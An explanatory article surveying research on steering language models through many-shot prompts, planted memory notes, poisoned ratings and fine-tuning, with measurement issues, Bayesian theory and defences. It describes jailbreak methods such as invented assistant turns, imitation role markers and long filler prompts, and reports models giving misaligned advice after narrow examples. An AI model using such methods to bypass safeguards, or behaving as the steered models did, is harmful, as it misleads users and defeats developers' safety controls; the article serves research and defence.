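# Steering a Language Model's Answers through Repeated Examples and Long Conversations

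## How a model's answers can be steered, and where the change is stored

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. A model's answer depends on the numbers stored in it during training and on the text it receives just before answering. Someone who can influence either can make a chosen answer more likely. In many methods, the attacker repeatedly supplies the same kind of example, objection, note or rating until the answers change.

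Suppose a quiz assistant answers questions with four options, A to D, and an attacker wants it to choose C whatever the question. The attacker could open with a few dozen solved questions whose answer is always C, and then ask a new one. Or the attacker could ask a question and keep objecting to any answer except C. If the assistant keeps notes between conversations, the attacker could get it to save a note that C is usually right in this course. If the developer collects ratings for later training, the attacker could approve every C answer and disapprove all others. An attacker with access to training could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, here all answered C.

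The user may see the same letter in all five cases, but the change is stored in different places. Where it is stored largely determines who can make the change, whom it affects and how to undo it.

### Context, memory and weights

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In the quiz, a single token, the letter, can decide the answer, and steering toward C means making that letter more probable. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. When the temperature is above zero, the same question can get a different answer each time.

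The probabilities come from the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes the usual order of training in its classification of attacks on AI. The developer first trains the model to predict the next token in a very large body of internet text, then trains it on a smaller set of good answers. The last step, a form of preference tuning, uses human comparisons of answers to make the answers people prefer more likely. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, so an hour of arguing about option C doesn't change them.

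The argument does change the context, which is the text the model reads before it answers: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved documents. A guide for developers from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes each request to a model as "independent and stateless". The software continues a conversation by sending the earlier messages again with every new one. OpenAI can also keep track of the conversation for the developer, but it still bills all the earlier text as input each time. When the developer's program resends the messages itself, it supplies both the user's messages and the assistant's replies, so someone with this kind of access can include replies that the model never gave.

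The context window, the maximum number of tokens in one request, limits how much text can be used to steer a model's answers. OpenAI lists a limit of 128,000 tokens for one of its 2024 models, enough for a great many solved quiz questions. A change made through the context lasts only while the text stays there, so a new conversation starts without it.

Agent memory removes that limit by saving notes from earlier conversations and putting them back into the context of later ones. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it. Users can review, correct and delete their memories, and a temporary chat creates none. ChatGPT looks for memories that seem relevant to the question, so a planted note may not affect every answer, and nothing in the new question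 shows when it does.

Over months, text from a conversation can also affect the weights of a later model if it is used, in some form, as training material. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use chats and remembered information to improve its models if the user has left the setting for this on.

### Who can change what

NIST sorts attackers by what they control. An attacker with query access can send messages to the model. One with resource control can alter documents or web pages that the model will read. One with training data control can insert or modify some of the training examples. One with model control can change the weights, either through a fine-tuning service or because the developer has published them. These categories apply to the quiz assistant roughly as follows.

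| Where the change sits | Who can make it | Whom it reaches | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The user, or the writer of a document the model retrieves | One conversation, or every conversation that retrieves the document | A new conversation, or removal of the document |
| Agent memory | The user, or an outsider whose link or document the assistant processes | Later conversations of that user | Deleting the note |
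| Weights of a fine-tuned copy | A fine-tuning customer, or anyone holding published weights | Everyone who uses the copy | Going back to the original model |
| Weights of the shared model | The developer, or people whose text or ratings enter its training | All users | Retraining or replacing the model |

Outsiders have already tried to alter assistants' memories, as in the memory row. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional notes in memory. They came from 31 ordinary businesses, in fields including health and finance. Typically, a company's web page had a "Summarize with AI" button that opened the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in, including an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted attempts and reports that their effectiveness varied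 between assistants and over time, but gives no success rate.

Fine-tuning is the most contained way to change weights. OpenAI's developer reference page *Create fine-tuning job* describes how it creates a new, separately named model from a customer's dataset, so a customer who trains only on C gets a copy that favors C, while everyone else keeps the original. OpenAI is restricting access to this service. A forum post, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes the company's notice that active customers can start new training jobs only through January 6, 2027, and that existing tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Other firms still sell fine-tuning, as Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) shows, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune a model whose weights are public.

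Ratings give an attacker much less control over the outcome but can affect more people. A user who rates every C answer highly is supplying poisoned examples, which are training examples or ratings intended to push the model toward the attacker's answer. These matter only if the developer trains on them, and even then everyone else's examples and ratings may outweigh them. If they do change the shared model, they affect people who have no connection to the attacker.

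### Forbidden answers and false ones

Attackers who steer a model usually want either an answer that the developer has tried to prevent, such as help with a crime, or a false or biased answer, as with the letter C or the promotional notes. NIST calls the first aim misuse enablement and classes the second as an integrity violation.

Someone who wants a forbidden answer is normally the user, and needs only a single conversation. A biased answer is usually meant for another person, so whoever wants it needs a way into other people's contexts, memories or models. A forbidden answer is easy to spot when the model should have refused. Bias is harder to detect because a biased answer can look exactly like an honest one, and in a single case may even be what the model would have answered anyway. Often people can detect the bias only by comparing answer rates over many questions.

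Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals and using preference tuning to make refusal more likely than compliance. This changes the probabilities without necessarily removing what the model learned earlier. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, a small, older model, 50 harmful requests 100 times each at an ordinary temperature. The requests were worded plainly, without a jailbreak (an attack that gets past refusal training). A scoring program picked one of the 100 replies to each request, and a second model judged the chosen reply a success for half of the requests. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, so the figure is rough. Still, a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse, and an attack can work by raising a probability of compliance that was already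 above zero.

### Attack success rate and the judge

Researchers usually measure how often a model gives forbidden answers by the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a judge finds that the model did what the attacker wanted. The judge may be a person, another language model or a list of refusal phrases. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the standard that researchers would apply if they could assess every response perfectly. Attack success rates are calculated from the judge's decisions, although the conclusions drawn from them are meant to be about that standard.

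Two ways of judging the same replies can give very different success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that also rated how specific and convincing each reply was counted 4 (2.7%). Part of the difference arose because, for one of the three models, 31 of 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English, so they contained neither a refusal nor any help.

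The number of tries also affects the reported success rate. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Nguyen and colleagues point out that when *p* is 1%, 90 tries give about a 60% chance. A paper that counts the best of 90 tries and a paper that counts single tries therefore report different quantities under the same name. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing such rates to a clinical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They consider two rates comparable when it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

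A success rate also needs a baseline, because models sometimes give unsafe answers to plain requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) put 264 requests to eight models, first plainly and then wrapped in known single-message attacks. The attacks raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a net increase of 7.57 percentage points. That increase is about 41% of the rate under attack. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack, perhaps because they recognised the attack or could not follow the disguised request, or because the judge misread the replies.

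That last possibility is plausible, because the automated judge passed 16.4% of the responses that humans labelled as violating and flagged 37.9% of those they labelled as safe. False alarms inflate the attack success rate, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes, but they also shrink measured differences. If a judge had those two error rates both with and without the attack, a true rise of 10 points would be measured as about 4.6, since the measured rise is the true rise multiplied by 1 − 0.164 − 0.379. This correction does not apply to the benchmark's own totals. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses could not produce an overall unsafe rate as low as 18.65%, so its false alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark than on the human-labelled set. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise.

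### Steering gain and the control group

Multiple-choice questions avoid much of this trouble, because a program can compare letters. The natural measure is steering gain, which is how much more often a model picks the attacker's answer after exposure than before. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (Sakib and Das, 2026) defined it for a quiz agent, with C as the target answer.

Suppose the assistant chose C on 12 of 100 questions before exposure and on 20 of the same 100 afterwards. The steering gain is 20% − 12%, or 8 percentage points. One could also describe the same eight-answer increase as C becoming two-thirds more common, which sounds larger.

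A net gain of eight answers for C means little on its own, because a model asked the same 100 questions twice at a temperature above zero will often change a few answers even without an attack. The same net gain could mean that eight answers switched to C and none switched away, or that fourteen switched to C and six switched away. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as eight to zero would occur less than 1% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as fourteen to six about 12% of the time.

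Seeing solved questions could also shift the assistant's choices whatever the letters were, for instance by leading it to reply with a bare letter where it used to reason first. To account for this, a control group gives the same model the same number of solved questions, with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D. If C rises from 12 to 17 in the control, only three of the eight points gained with the one-sided examples are due to their one-sidedness. Reporting accuracy, or counting only questions whose right answer is not C, also helps, because a model may pick C more often by getting more questions right.

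### What different experiments can show

Researchers mostly test the routes one at a time. Putting many examples into one prompt is the cleanest design, because the experimenter can vary only the number of examples and measure how the effect grows. This design cannot show whether the effect lasts after the conversation ends. Attacks that escalate over several turns (a turn is one user message and its reply) are closer to how a determined person behaves. But the attacker adapts to each reply and gets more tries, so it is hard to separate the effect of escalating gradually from that of having more tries. Experiments that pressure a model to abandon a correct answer use questions with known answers, so researchers can count how often it does.

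In memory experiments, researchers plant a note in one session and ask the question in another to test whether the note still affects the answer. In fine-tuning experiments, they compare a trained copy of a model with the original, with no attack text in either one's context. These experiments can also show how few poisoned examples are enough to change the model's answers. Measuring how long a shift lasts requires testing the model again after more conversation or training. Evidence from public systems, such as Microsoft's count of links, shows that people try to steer models outside the laboratory, but seldom shows how often they succeed.

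Detection needs separate trials that include harmless conversations, so that false alarms show up. *SoK*, a survey of multi-turn attacks (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), stresses that the monitor in a working product differs from the judge in an experiment. Unlike the judge, the monitor isn't given the attacker's goal, and it may receive only one turn at a time.

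## Theory: why repeated examples change the next answer

In-context learning is a change in a model's answers caused by examples in its context, with no change to its weights. The best-developed explanation of it uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces the effect to the documents that models learn from. A document usually keeps to one subject and one style, so a model predicts the later words better if it can infer the kind of document from the earlier ones. Solved questions in a prompt provide the same sort of evidence. If every answer so far is C, the text looks less like an ordinary answer key and more like one in which the answer is always C.

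### Posterior odds

Suppose there are only two ways the text can go on: the model's usual behaviour and the behaviour the attacker wants. The odds of the attacker's behaviour after the model has read *n* examples, called the posterior odds, are

posterior odds = starting odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × … × factorₙ

The factor for an example is its probability under the attacker's behaviour divided by its probability under the usual one. An example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 has a factor of 1.5. If the two probabilities are equal, the factor is 1 and the example changes nothing. In the quiz, if the key marks C for a question whose right answer is A, that is strong evidence for an all-C key, because an honest key would almost never do so. A question whose right answer is C is weaker evidence, because an honest key would also mark it C. The account requires only that the model's probabilities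 change roughly as if it explicitly multiplied these factors.

The table gives the probability of the attacker's behaviour when the starting odds are 1 to 10,000 and every factor is 1.5. It also shows two variations.

| Examples | Odds 1 to 10,000, factor 1.5 | Odds 1 to 1,000,000, factor 1.5 | Odds 1 to 10,000, factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.006% | 0.03% |
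| 20 | 25% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| 30 | 95% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 40 | 99.9% | 92% | 0.5% |
| Examples needed to pass even odds | 23 | 35 | 97 |

In the first column, the probability barely changes over the first ten examples, then rises from 25% to 95% between the twentieth and the thirtieth. A tester who stopped at ten would have seen little sign of a problem, even though the odds were growing at the same rate throughout.

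The number of examples needed to reach even odds is log(1/starting odds) ÷ log(factor). If safety training cuts the starting odds a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, the attacker needs 12 more examples. Another hundredfold cut would add only 11 or 12 more. Shrinking the factor does more, because it weakens every example. With starting odds of 1 in 10,000, the attacker needs 97 examples if the factor is 1.1, and no number of examples is enough if it is exactly 1.

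Preference tuning in its standard mathematical form can't bring the starting odds to zero, which would block the shift altogether. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, restates the known result that the ideal outcome of such training multiplies each answer's old probability by an exponential function of its reward. With finite rewards, that multiplier can be tiny but never zero.

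### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved component, with weight *α*, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − *α*. They also assume that every sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and +1, and that the bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number *γ* whatever the prompt. Finally, they assume that the two components remain distinguishable: each further sentence drawn from the bad component adds, on average, more than *β* to the log of the odds in its favour. Under these assumptions, some prompt can bring the whole model's average score to within *ε* of *γ*, and the number of sentences it needs is

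(1/*β*) × (log(1/*α*) + log(1/*ε*) + log 4)

With *α* at 1 in 10,000, *β* equal to log 1.5 and *ε* at 0.1, that comes to about 32 sentences. This is more than the 23 in the worked example because the theorem requires the bad component to dominate, which takes more than even odds.

The same framework covers some common precautions. Sampling several replies and keeping the best-behaved one lengthens the required prompt only by the logarithm of the number of replies. A fixed safety instruction lengthens it in proportion to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's early refusals become part of the context and count as evidence for good behaviour, so the attacker must write more text than in a single prompt for the guarantee to hold.

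The theorem proves that such a prompt exists, but not that an attacker can find it. The proof builds the prompt by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. The guarantee also covers only the next sentence, so it doesn't ensure a long and useful harmful answer, and it doesn't account for any separate filter that reads the prompt or the reply. The mixture assumption is easy to satisfy, since any distribution can be split into two parts. The result depends mainly on the assumption that the parts stay distinguishable however long the prompt gets, although Wolf and colleagues show that a version of the result still holds if the difference fades slowly.

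To test the idea, they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave disagreeably, as a stand-in for the bad component, and prompted the original chat model with the copy's text. The original's behaviour moved toward the copy's at a rate that implied a turning point at about three sentences. A standard safety instruction delayed the shift by about one sentence.

They also repeated the experiment on the version of the model without safety training, and their estimate of *β* was about five times smaller. They take this as only a hint that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that each example of it counts for more. That could undo the benefit of the training: with starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and a factor of 3 per example, bad behaviour becomes more likely than not after 13 examples, sooner than in the original case, where the starting odds were much higher.

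### Fitting the curve to real models

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayes' rule to derive a curve for how the probability of a behaviour rises with the number of examples. The curve's parameters are the starting probabilities, the probability of an example under each behaviour, and a coefficient for how much each example counts. The paper compares this curve with three curves that don't describe a mechanism, using both toy and real models. The toy models were small networks trained on artificial text from five known sources, and the real ones were seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better.

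| Curve | Toy models, fitted to all the data | Toy models, last 95% predicted from first 5% | Real models, fitted to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.0279 | 0.0493 | 0.1628 |
| Power law | 0.0274 | 0.0621 | 0.1675 |
| Bounded power law | 0.0272 | 0.1138 | 0.1637 |
| Logistic | 0.0268 | 0.0814 | 0.1599 |

The Bayesian formula was clearly better than the other three at predicting the rest of a toy model's curve from its beginning. On real models, all four did about equally well, and Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Bayes' rule predicts an S-shaped rise, but other formulas produce one too.

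The fitted parameters can still help show what safety training changes. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, and found that the tuned version started with lower probabilities of unsafe behaviour but still reached high ones given enough examples. This resembles the second column of the first table, where the shift comes later but is no smaller. The result may not generalize, because in the toy models a common form of preference tuning changed more than the starting probabilities, and all four curves fitted worse the longer the tuning went on.

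Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, dropped the assumption that every example counts equally. Earlier measurements had found a power law in the number of examples, so they let the evidence grow more slowly than the count:

log of posterior odds = *b* + *k* × *N*^*s*

Here *b* is the log of the starting odds, *N* is the number of examples, *k* is the strength of the evidence and *s* is a number below 1. Because *s* is below 1, evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples, so low starting odds help a defender more. In the worked example, cutting the starting odds a hundredfold means an attacker needs 1.5 times as much evidence. If evidence grew with the square root of the number of examples (*s* = 0.5), that would take 2.25 times as many examples.

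Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B and five personas that the model normally avoids, including a psychopathic and a narcissistic one. They gave the model up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fit the persona, then measured the probability that its answer to a new question would also fit. They also varied the starting odds directly through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. The formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona took over.

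Those correlations are high, but the predictions were for new steering strengths on personas already used in the fit, so they don't show that one could forecast the turning point for an untested behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many prompts, and a single prompt may differ from the average. They tested models with no more than 9 billion parameters.

In *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026) apply the odds formula to larger models that accept both images and text. In the text-only version, twelve harmful examples raised the attack success rate from 10.8% to 46.9% on GPT-5.4 and from 19.3% to 50.5% on Gemini 3.5. They interpret the steady rise as support for the formula, but almost any theory of these attacks would predict one. A stricter test is whether each additional group of four examples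 multiplies the odds by the same factor. If we treat the success rate as the probability of the harmful behaviour, the first four examples multiplied GPT-5.4's odds by about 3.4, the next four by 1.3 and the last four by 1.6. For Gemini 3.5, the factors were 2.5, 1.1 and 1.5. The first four examples had the largest effect on both models, which fits Bigelow and colleagues' version better than a constant factor.

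Harmless examples have the opposite effect, since each one divides the odds. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 eight text examples, only two of them harmful, the attack success rate was 12.2%, close to the rate with none. As a defence, they added harmless examples just before the user's question. On Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller open model, adding them to every prompt cut text attack success from 53% to 36%, but also lowered the average score on ordinary benchmarks from 72.1 to 70.3. When they used a detector to select which prompts received the examples and to refuse the most suspicious ones outright, attack success was 24% and the average benchmark score was 71.5.

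### Does the order of the examples matter?

Multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the formula were exact, twenty all-C examples followed by twenty honest ones would produce the same odds as the same forty shuffled together. Real models are sensitive to order. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) based a formal objection on this kind of inconsistency.

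Their test, the martingale property, rests on the idea that a Bayesian learner can't learn from data it generated itself. For example, a model might see 50 coin flips and estimate the chance of heads, then generate more flips, add them to the context, and estimate again. If the model is Bayesian, its average estimate over many repetitions should stay the same. Most models passed when they generated 25 more flips, with GPT-4 the main exception, but more of them drifted with 100. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, though they tested it only on small artificial datasets and on models now several generations old.

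Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that these results rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and measure how much worse the models' predictions are. After 256 coin flips, the predictions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model were worse than the Bayesian ones by 0.020 bits per flip, and those of the 14-billion-parameter version by 0.011. For scale, the result of a fair coin flip carries one bit. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, likewise find that models broadly follow Bayes' rule, and that their errors come mainly from poor starting odds.

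A more mathematical defence helps less here. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, prove that the best possible in-context predictor is Bayesian, and that its uncertainty about the type of task shrinks exponentially as examples are added. But their proof uses a simplified network that gives every example equal weight regardless of position, so order effects can't arise in it.

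Coin flips are also very different from refusals. Zhang and colleagues tested a closer case by spreading the examples from their single-prompt attack over the turns of a conversation. Success on Qwen3-VL-8B still rose with the number of examples, and they conclude that placement doesn't matter. With eight examples, though, the success rates were 4 to 6 points lower than in a single prompt. The odds formula therefore seems to explain the shape of the rise but not to predict the effect of a particular arrangement, and experimenters who use only one order may partly be measuring the effect of that order.

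*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead describes the process as close to fine-tuning that happens while the model reads, with harmful examples gradually moving the model's internal representation of the question away from the region associated with refusal. The two descriptions may be compatible, since Fan treats fine-tuning and in-context learning as two approximations to the same Bayesian prediction. But they differ on the paper's proposed defence, which adds one fixed safety example at the end of the prompt. In the odds formula, an example has the same effect anywhere in the prompt, and a single example would have to divide the odds by about 11,000 to undo 23 examples that each multiply the odds by 1.5.

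## Experiments with many examples in one prompt

If each example shifts the odds a little, a long enough prompt should outweigh a model's safety training. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed that this works on commercial models. The attack is a single prompt containing dozens or hundreds of invented exchanges in which an assistant behaves as the attacker wants, followed by the attacker's real question. The longest context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million during 2023, which made room for hundreds of examples.

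The team generated the exchanges with a model that had not been trained to refuse requests, then shuffled them and formatted them as an ordinary dialogue. Inserting this invented conversation history requires developer access, because chat products such as ChatGPT don't allow it. Studying conversations in which the model writes its own replies requires different experiments.

Most of the tests used Claude 2.0, which Anthropic released in 2023. They covered three tasks: requests for harmful help, for example with deception or regulated goods; yes-or-no questions about personality traits such as psychopathy; and harmless questions to which the attacker wanted insulting replies. Five examples had no effect on these tasks, while 256 worked consistently. On the harmful requests, the success rate was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. The personality questions are the closest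 match to the quiz assistant case, since the target is a single short answer. On those, about 128 examples were enough for all five models tested: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B.

The examples didn't have to be about the same subject as the final question. When the attacker wanted help with deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but a mixture of examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. An attacker could therefore use the method without already having the kind of answers they want.

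### The power law

Success rates show little while an attack still fails nearly every time, so Anil and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer. Averaged over many questions, it followed a power law:

−log P(target answer after *n* examples) = *C* × *n*^(−*α*) + *K*

The left side is the negative log-probability of the answer, which is 0 when the answer is certain and grows as it becomes less likely. *C* sets the height of the curve, and the exponent *α* sets how fast it falls as examples accumulate. *K* is the floor that the curve approaches. When *K* is 0, the curve is a straight line on a chart with both axes logarithmic, and *α* is its steepness, which is why the literature calls *α* the slope.

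Suppose *C* is 4, *α* is 0.5 and *K* is 0. The negative log-probability is then 4 after one example, 1 after 16 and 0.5 after 64, or probabilities of about 2%, 37% and 61%. The table continues this invented case and shows three ways a defence might change it.

| Examples | Original curve | Height doubled (*C* = 8) | Exponent halved (*α* = 0.25) | Floor added (*C* = 3, *K* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
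| 1 | 2% | 0.03% | 2% | 2% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% | 25% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% | 30% |
| 1,024 | 88% | 78% | 49% | 33% |

Of these defences, doubling the height reduces the probability most at one example, from 2% to 0.03%, but the attacker can undo this completely by using four times as many examples. Halving the exponent has no effect at one example, but the attacker then needs 4,096 examples to reach 61%. With the floor, the probability never exceeds 37%.

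These conversions to percentages make sense for short answers, such as a letter or "yes". For a long harmful reply, the measured values are in the hundreds, because the exact wording of any long text is improbable. A fall in the curve still means the reply has become more likely, but it doesn't measure the attack success rate.

The team found the same kind of curve on six harmless question sets, on topics including trivia, logic and common sense. They took this as some evidence that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning. If so, a defence that blocks the attack could also stop a model from learning from a user's legitimate examples. The similarity of the curves is only weak support for a shared mechanism, because many different formulas fit Arora and colleagues' data equally well.

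Among models of different sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones had larger exponents on many tasks, so they were more vulnerable by this measure. If the exponent in the worked case rose from 0.5 to 0.6, the attacker would need about 10 examples to reach 37%, down from 16. The training recipe was roughly constant across these models, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a newer and larger model with different safety training is easier to attack.

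### Why training only delayed the attack

Anil and colleagues fitted the curve at several points during training to see how safety training changed it. Supervised training on good answers and reinforcement learning, a form of preference tuning, both raised the curve but left its exponent about the same, as in the table's second column of percentages. The plain request became much less likely to succeed, but each further example helped the attacker as before.

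The researchers then trained the model directly against the attack, using prompts with up to ten harmful examples and rewarding or demonstrating a harmless reply. On prompts with up to 30 examples, the result was the same. They concluded that this kind of training increases the number of examples the attack needs but does not prevent it. That may be enough if the required prompt no longer fits in the context window. However, they found that combining the many-shot attack with another kind of jailbreak reduced the number of examples needed.

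In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), the second of whom had also worked on the original study, got a better result on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Their defence combines input sanitization with fine-tuning. Sanitization removes from the user's text the special markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply, so an attacker can only use imitations. The model is also fine-tuned on about 4,000 examples, including ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a proper reply. Half of these attacks used imitation markers.

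The table shows the share of inappropriate replies, averaged across two language-model judges. The prompts contained 48 examples, except those for the third set of harmful requests, which contained 28.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitization | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
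| Insults | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, in some sets completely, which the earlier study had failed to achieve. Ackerman and Panickssery credit the imitation markers, because a model trained without them resisted only attacks like those in its training set. They are more cautious about the success of sanitization alone, because a model this small may not recognise an unfamiliar marker as the start of a reply, while a stronger model might. In the original experiments on Claude 2.0, changing the markers did not change the slope and, if anything, seemed to help the attacker.

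The side effects were small. The tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a new task from examples just as well. In long harmless conversations, though, the judges preferred the original model's replies in 52% to 59% of comparisons and the tuned model's in 18% to 23%, apparently because the tuned model's style had changed.

The main doubt is whether the tuned model would hold up against longer prompts. On the first set of harmful requests, the slope was not quite flat, and the two researchers estimated that the model would start to comply at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered such an attack impossible because they put the model's context window at 8,192 tokens. But Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack would fit.

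A developer can also defend a model without retraining it, by adding text to the prompt. Anil and colleagues tried two versions against a 205-example attack that succeeded 61% of the time on requests for deception. Putting examples of refusals before the attack lowered the rate only to 54%. Putting a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the attack lowered it to 2%. They didn't measure how the warning affects ordinary use. Added text can make a model perform worse even when nobody is attacking. The defence of Zhang and colleagues, for example, lowered benchmark scores.

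### Harmful content or sheer length?

Adding examples to a prompt also makes it longer, and the original experiments increased both together. Kim and colleagues separated them by filling prompts of the same length with different material. Some held 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful exchanges, and others held harmless exchanges, a single repeated exchange, ordinary prose or meaningless placeholder text. Each prompt ended with one of 50 harmful requests that models had refused when asked without this material. The tests covered models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with GPT-4o as the judge.

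Prompt length mattered much more than the number of examples. The attack success rate rose sharply as prompts neared 128,000 tokens, whether they held 128 exchanges or 2,048. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. Repeating one exchange also worked better than using 512 different harmful ones on those models, and placeholder text worked at least as well as the harmful examples.

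The success rate also peaked early, at about 512 to 1,024 tokens, then declined and recovered only near the maximum length, rather than rising steadily as the power law would predict.

Most of the comparisons opened with a malicious instruction, which is itself a jailbreak. When the opening instruction was safe, the models mostly kept refusing until the prompt was close to its maximum length. So the filler experiments mainly measure how much prompt length weakens a model's resistance to another attack. They also tested only forbidden answers. Placeholder text may make a model less likely to refuse, but it contains nothing to steer a quiz assistant toward C, so someone who wants a particular false answer still has to supply examples of it.

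Comparing Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning may help to reconcile the two studies. Before tuning, harmful examples raised the success rate and harmless ones didn't, as the odds formula predicts. After tuning, harmful examples had less effect and harmless ones had more. Meta, the developer, had reported training Llama 3.1 against many-shot attacks. That training may have taught the model to resist long runs of harmful exchanges without reducing the effect of long prompts in general, though Kim and colleagues did not test this explanation.

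The studies also differ on whether variety helps. Mixed topics were decisive in the original experiments but gave no consistent advantage in the 2025 ones. Kim and colleagues point out that their examples came from public datasets, while the earlier team generated new ones, so novelty may have mattered more than variety. Zhang and colleagues found that examples from more categories of harm raised success in models that accept images, which agrees with the original result.

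Longer prompts do not always make a model more compliant. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave models harmful tasks that required using software tools several times, and padded the prompts with random tokens. At 200,000 tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate had fallen from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half its starting rate according to the results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. Grok 4 Fast's lower refusal rate did not mean that it carried out more harmful tasks, because its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero by 200,000 tokens. A model that has lost track of its task may neither refuse nor help, which is one reason to measure how many harmful tasks a model completes as well as how many it refuses.

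### Narrow examples, broad misbehaviour

In the experiments so far, the attacker wants more of the behaviour in the examples, but a few examples can also change answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw this effect, which they named emergent misalignment, when models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer began to give bad answers on other subjects. Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* that examples in the prompt can produce it too. They attributed it to a conflict between staying safe and following the context.

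Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, examined what in the prompt causes the effect. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro eight examples of an assistant giving reckless financial advice, then asked it one of 64 questions, most of them on other subjects. A second model judged 30.6% of the answers to be both coherent and misaligned, and 32.3% when the examples were about extreme sports. When asked about loneliness after a move abroad, for instance, the model advised cutting off all contact with friends and family at home. On the 35 questions furthest from money, danger, health and crime, the rates were almost as high, at 28.6% and 31.4%.

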